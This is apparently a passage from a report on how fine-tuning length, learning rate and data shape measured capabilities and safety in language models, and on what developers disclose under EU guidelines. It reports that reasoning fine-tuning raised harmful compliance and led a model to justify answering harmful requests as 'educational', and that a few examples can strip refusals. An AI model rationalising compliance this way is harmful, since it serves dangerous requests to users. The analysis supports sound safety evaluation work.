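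Incoherent answers can distort such comparisons even more. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen3-4B model answered many safety requests with a single character, and the judge, Llama Guard, labeled many of these replies unsafe. The most accurate LoRA checkpoint for this task scored 48.7 percent harmful, compared with 27.0 percent before fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA appeared to cut this to 5.8 percent. Much of that apparent reduction may have occurred because the SafeLoRA model still wrote sentences, which the judge could score properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to another model, alongside any safety score.

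The effect of training longer depended on the scoring method. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, the share of harmful responses fell between the first and fifth epochs, but by a second judge's scores, the model complied with more harmful requests.

### Conclusions drawn from a short run

Many researchers have concluded that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems improves math and little else. Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) reproduced this finding with one epoch of training, then trained for longer.

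The training run fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model, on 20,480 math problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model. It used batches of 256 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for eight epochs, or 640 steps. The table gives test scores in percent, averaged over three seeds, and the average length of the science answers.

| Step | Math | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Length of science answers (tokens) |
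|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

A researcher who stopped at step 80 would report that the training harmed instruction following, but by step 640 the model followed instructions better than it had at the start.

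The dip probably came from answers being cut off, not from the model losing knowledge and relearning it. At step 20 the model wrote extremely long answers, and the tests cut them off at 32,768 tokens, so many presumably never reached a conclusion. The learning rate is also an unlikely cause, because it was still warming up then and had reached less than a third of its peak.

A lower learning rate made instruction following worse. Two epochs at 10⁻⁵ brought the model to 88.9 percent on math, close to the 90.5 percent it reached after one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁵. But it scored only 41.6 percent on following instructions, compared with 54.3 percent at the higher rate, because it was still in the dip. This contradicts the usual advice to lower the rate to preserve old abilities, but the result comes from a base model learning a very different style of answer. Someone adapting a finished assistant to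 a small task shouldn't expect the same.

Whether longer training helped depended on the learning rate schedule. Ren and colleagues doubled the run to 16 epochs and tried three schedules. With the original peak rate and cosine decay, the scores held steady or kept improving. Holding the rate constant caused some decline late in the run. When they also doubled the rate to 10⁻⁴, the programming score peaked at 51.3 percent but ended at 30.9 percent, below its starting point, and the math score declined too.

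That last run was also erratic. Its science score was 42.3 percent at step 960 and 57.2 percent at step 1,120. A study that saved only the first of those checkpoints could have reached the opposite conclusion from one that saved only the second.

Recovery also depended on the model and the data. The science score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights never recovered. Granite-4.1-8B's score on following instructions fell from 55.2 percent to 26.5 percent and ended at only 42.3 percent, though the researchers count this model as a clear case of recovery. When the 14-billion-weight model was trained on short, uneven human-written solutions to the same math problems, its programming score ended far below where it began.

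Safety did not recover. On 300 harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of fully harmful answers rose from 20.0 percent before training to 53.7 percent after 640 steps. The average across the run's checkpoints was 44.8 percent, so some earlier checkpoints were less harmful, and a shorter run would have understated both the harm and the benefit of training.

The number of steps doesn't explain the loss of safety by itself. Ren and colleagues trained another copy for 640 steps on the same problems and final solutions, with the long reasoning removed, and its rate rose only to 23.3 percent. The model trained on long reasoning often generated a justification for answering, such as that the request was educational. Simple text rules detected this pattern in 67.3 percent of its answers, compared with 31.0 percent for the other copy and 6.3 percent before training. Longer reasoning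 gives these rules more text to match, so the true difference may be smaller.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw harm fall in later epochs, so a short run would have *overstated* the damage in their experiments. They used finished chat models and tasks with brief answers or solutions, so both results can be true. Together, the results give no general rule for predicting the safety of a long run from a short one.

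### What developers disclose

A reader needs to know more than the number of steps and the batch size to judge whether a finding would hold at another training budget. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 steps with batches of 32. The run that went through about 2,500 problems eight times had a science score of 59.9 percent, while the run that went through 20,000 problems once scored 46.8 percent.

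Academic teams increasingly publish what others need to check their claims at other training budgets. Ren and colleagues released their code, data and intermediate checkpoints, so others can test points in the run that the paper doesn't discuss. Hossain and colleagues' toolkit requires users to state every attack setting. But a team can disclose all its settings without having had a reason for choosing them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, took their learning rate from the documentation of a popular training library. If many studies use the same defaults, their results can agree and still provide little evidence about other settings.

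Developers of closed models rarely publish the learning rates or step counts used in their own safety training. Customers who fine-tune these models can't always report the actual learning rate either. When Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o, they could set it only relative to a default, which makes the result hard to compare with a run at a stated rate on an open model.

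Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company then has its own duties under EU law, such as documenting the modification.

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate its compute before training and doesn't need a judge model. But the threshold is far above the budgets at which safety changes. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, a third of the pretraining compute would be enough to fine-tune on about 6.9 billion tokens, roughly 3,300 times as many as it took to overcome their best defense. The 640-step run that raised harmful answers from 20.0 to 53.7 percent processed at most 3.2 billion tokens. That is about 1 percent of the original compute if the developer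 pretrained the model on 20 tokens per weight, and less if it used more, as developers typically do.

The guideline is meant to assign responsibility for large modifications, not to measure safety. A customer can remove a model's refusals with ten examples and stay far below the guideline's threshold. Continued pretraining on harmless text can exceed that threshold without changing how the model responds to dangerous requests.
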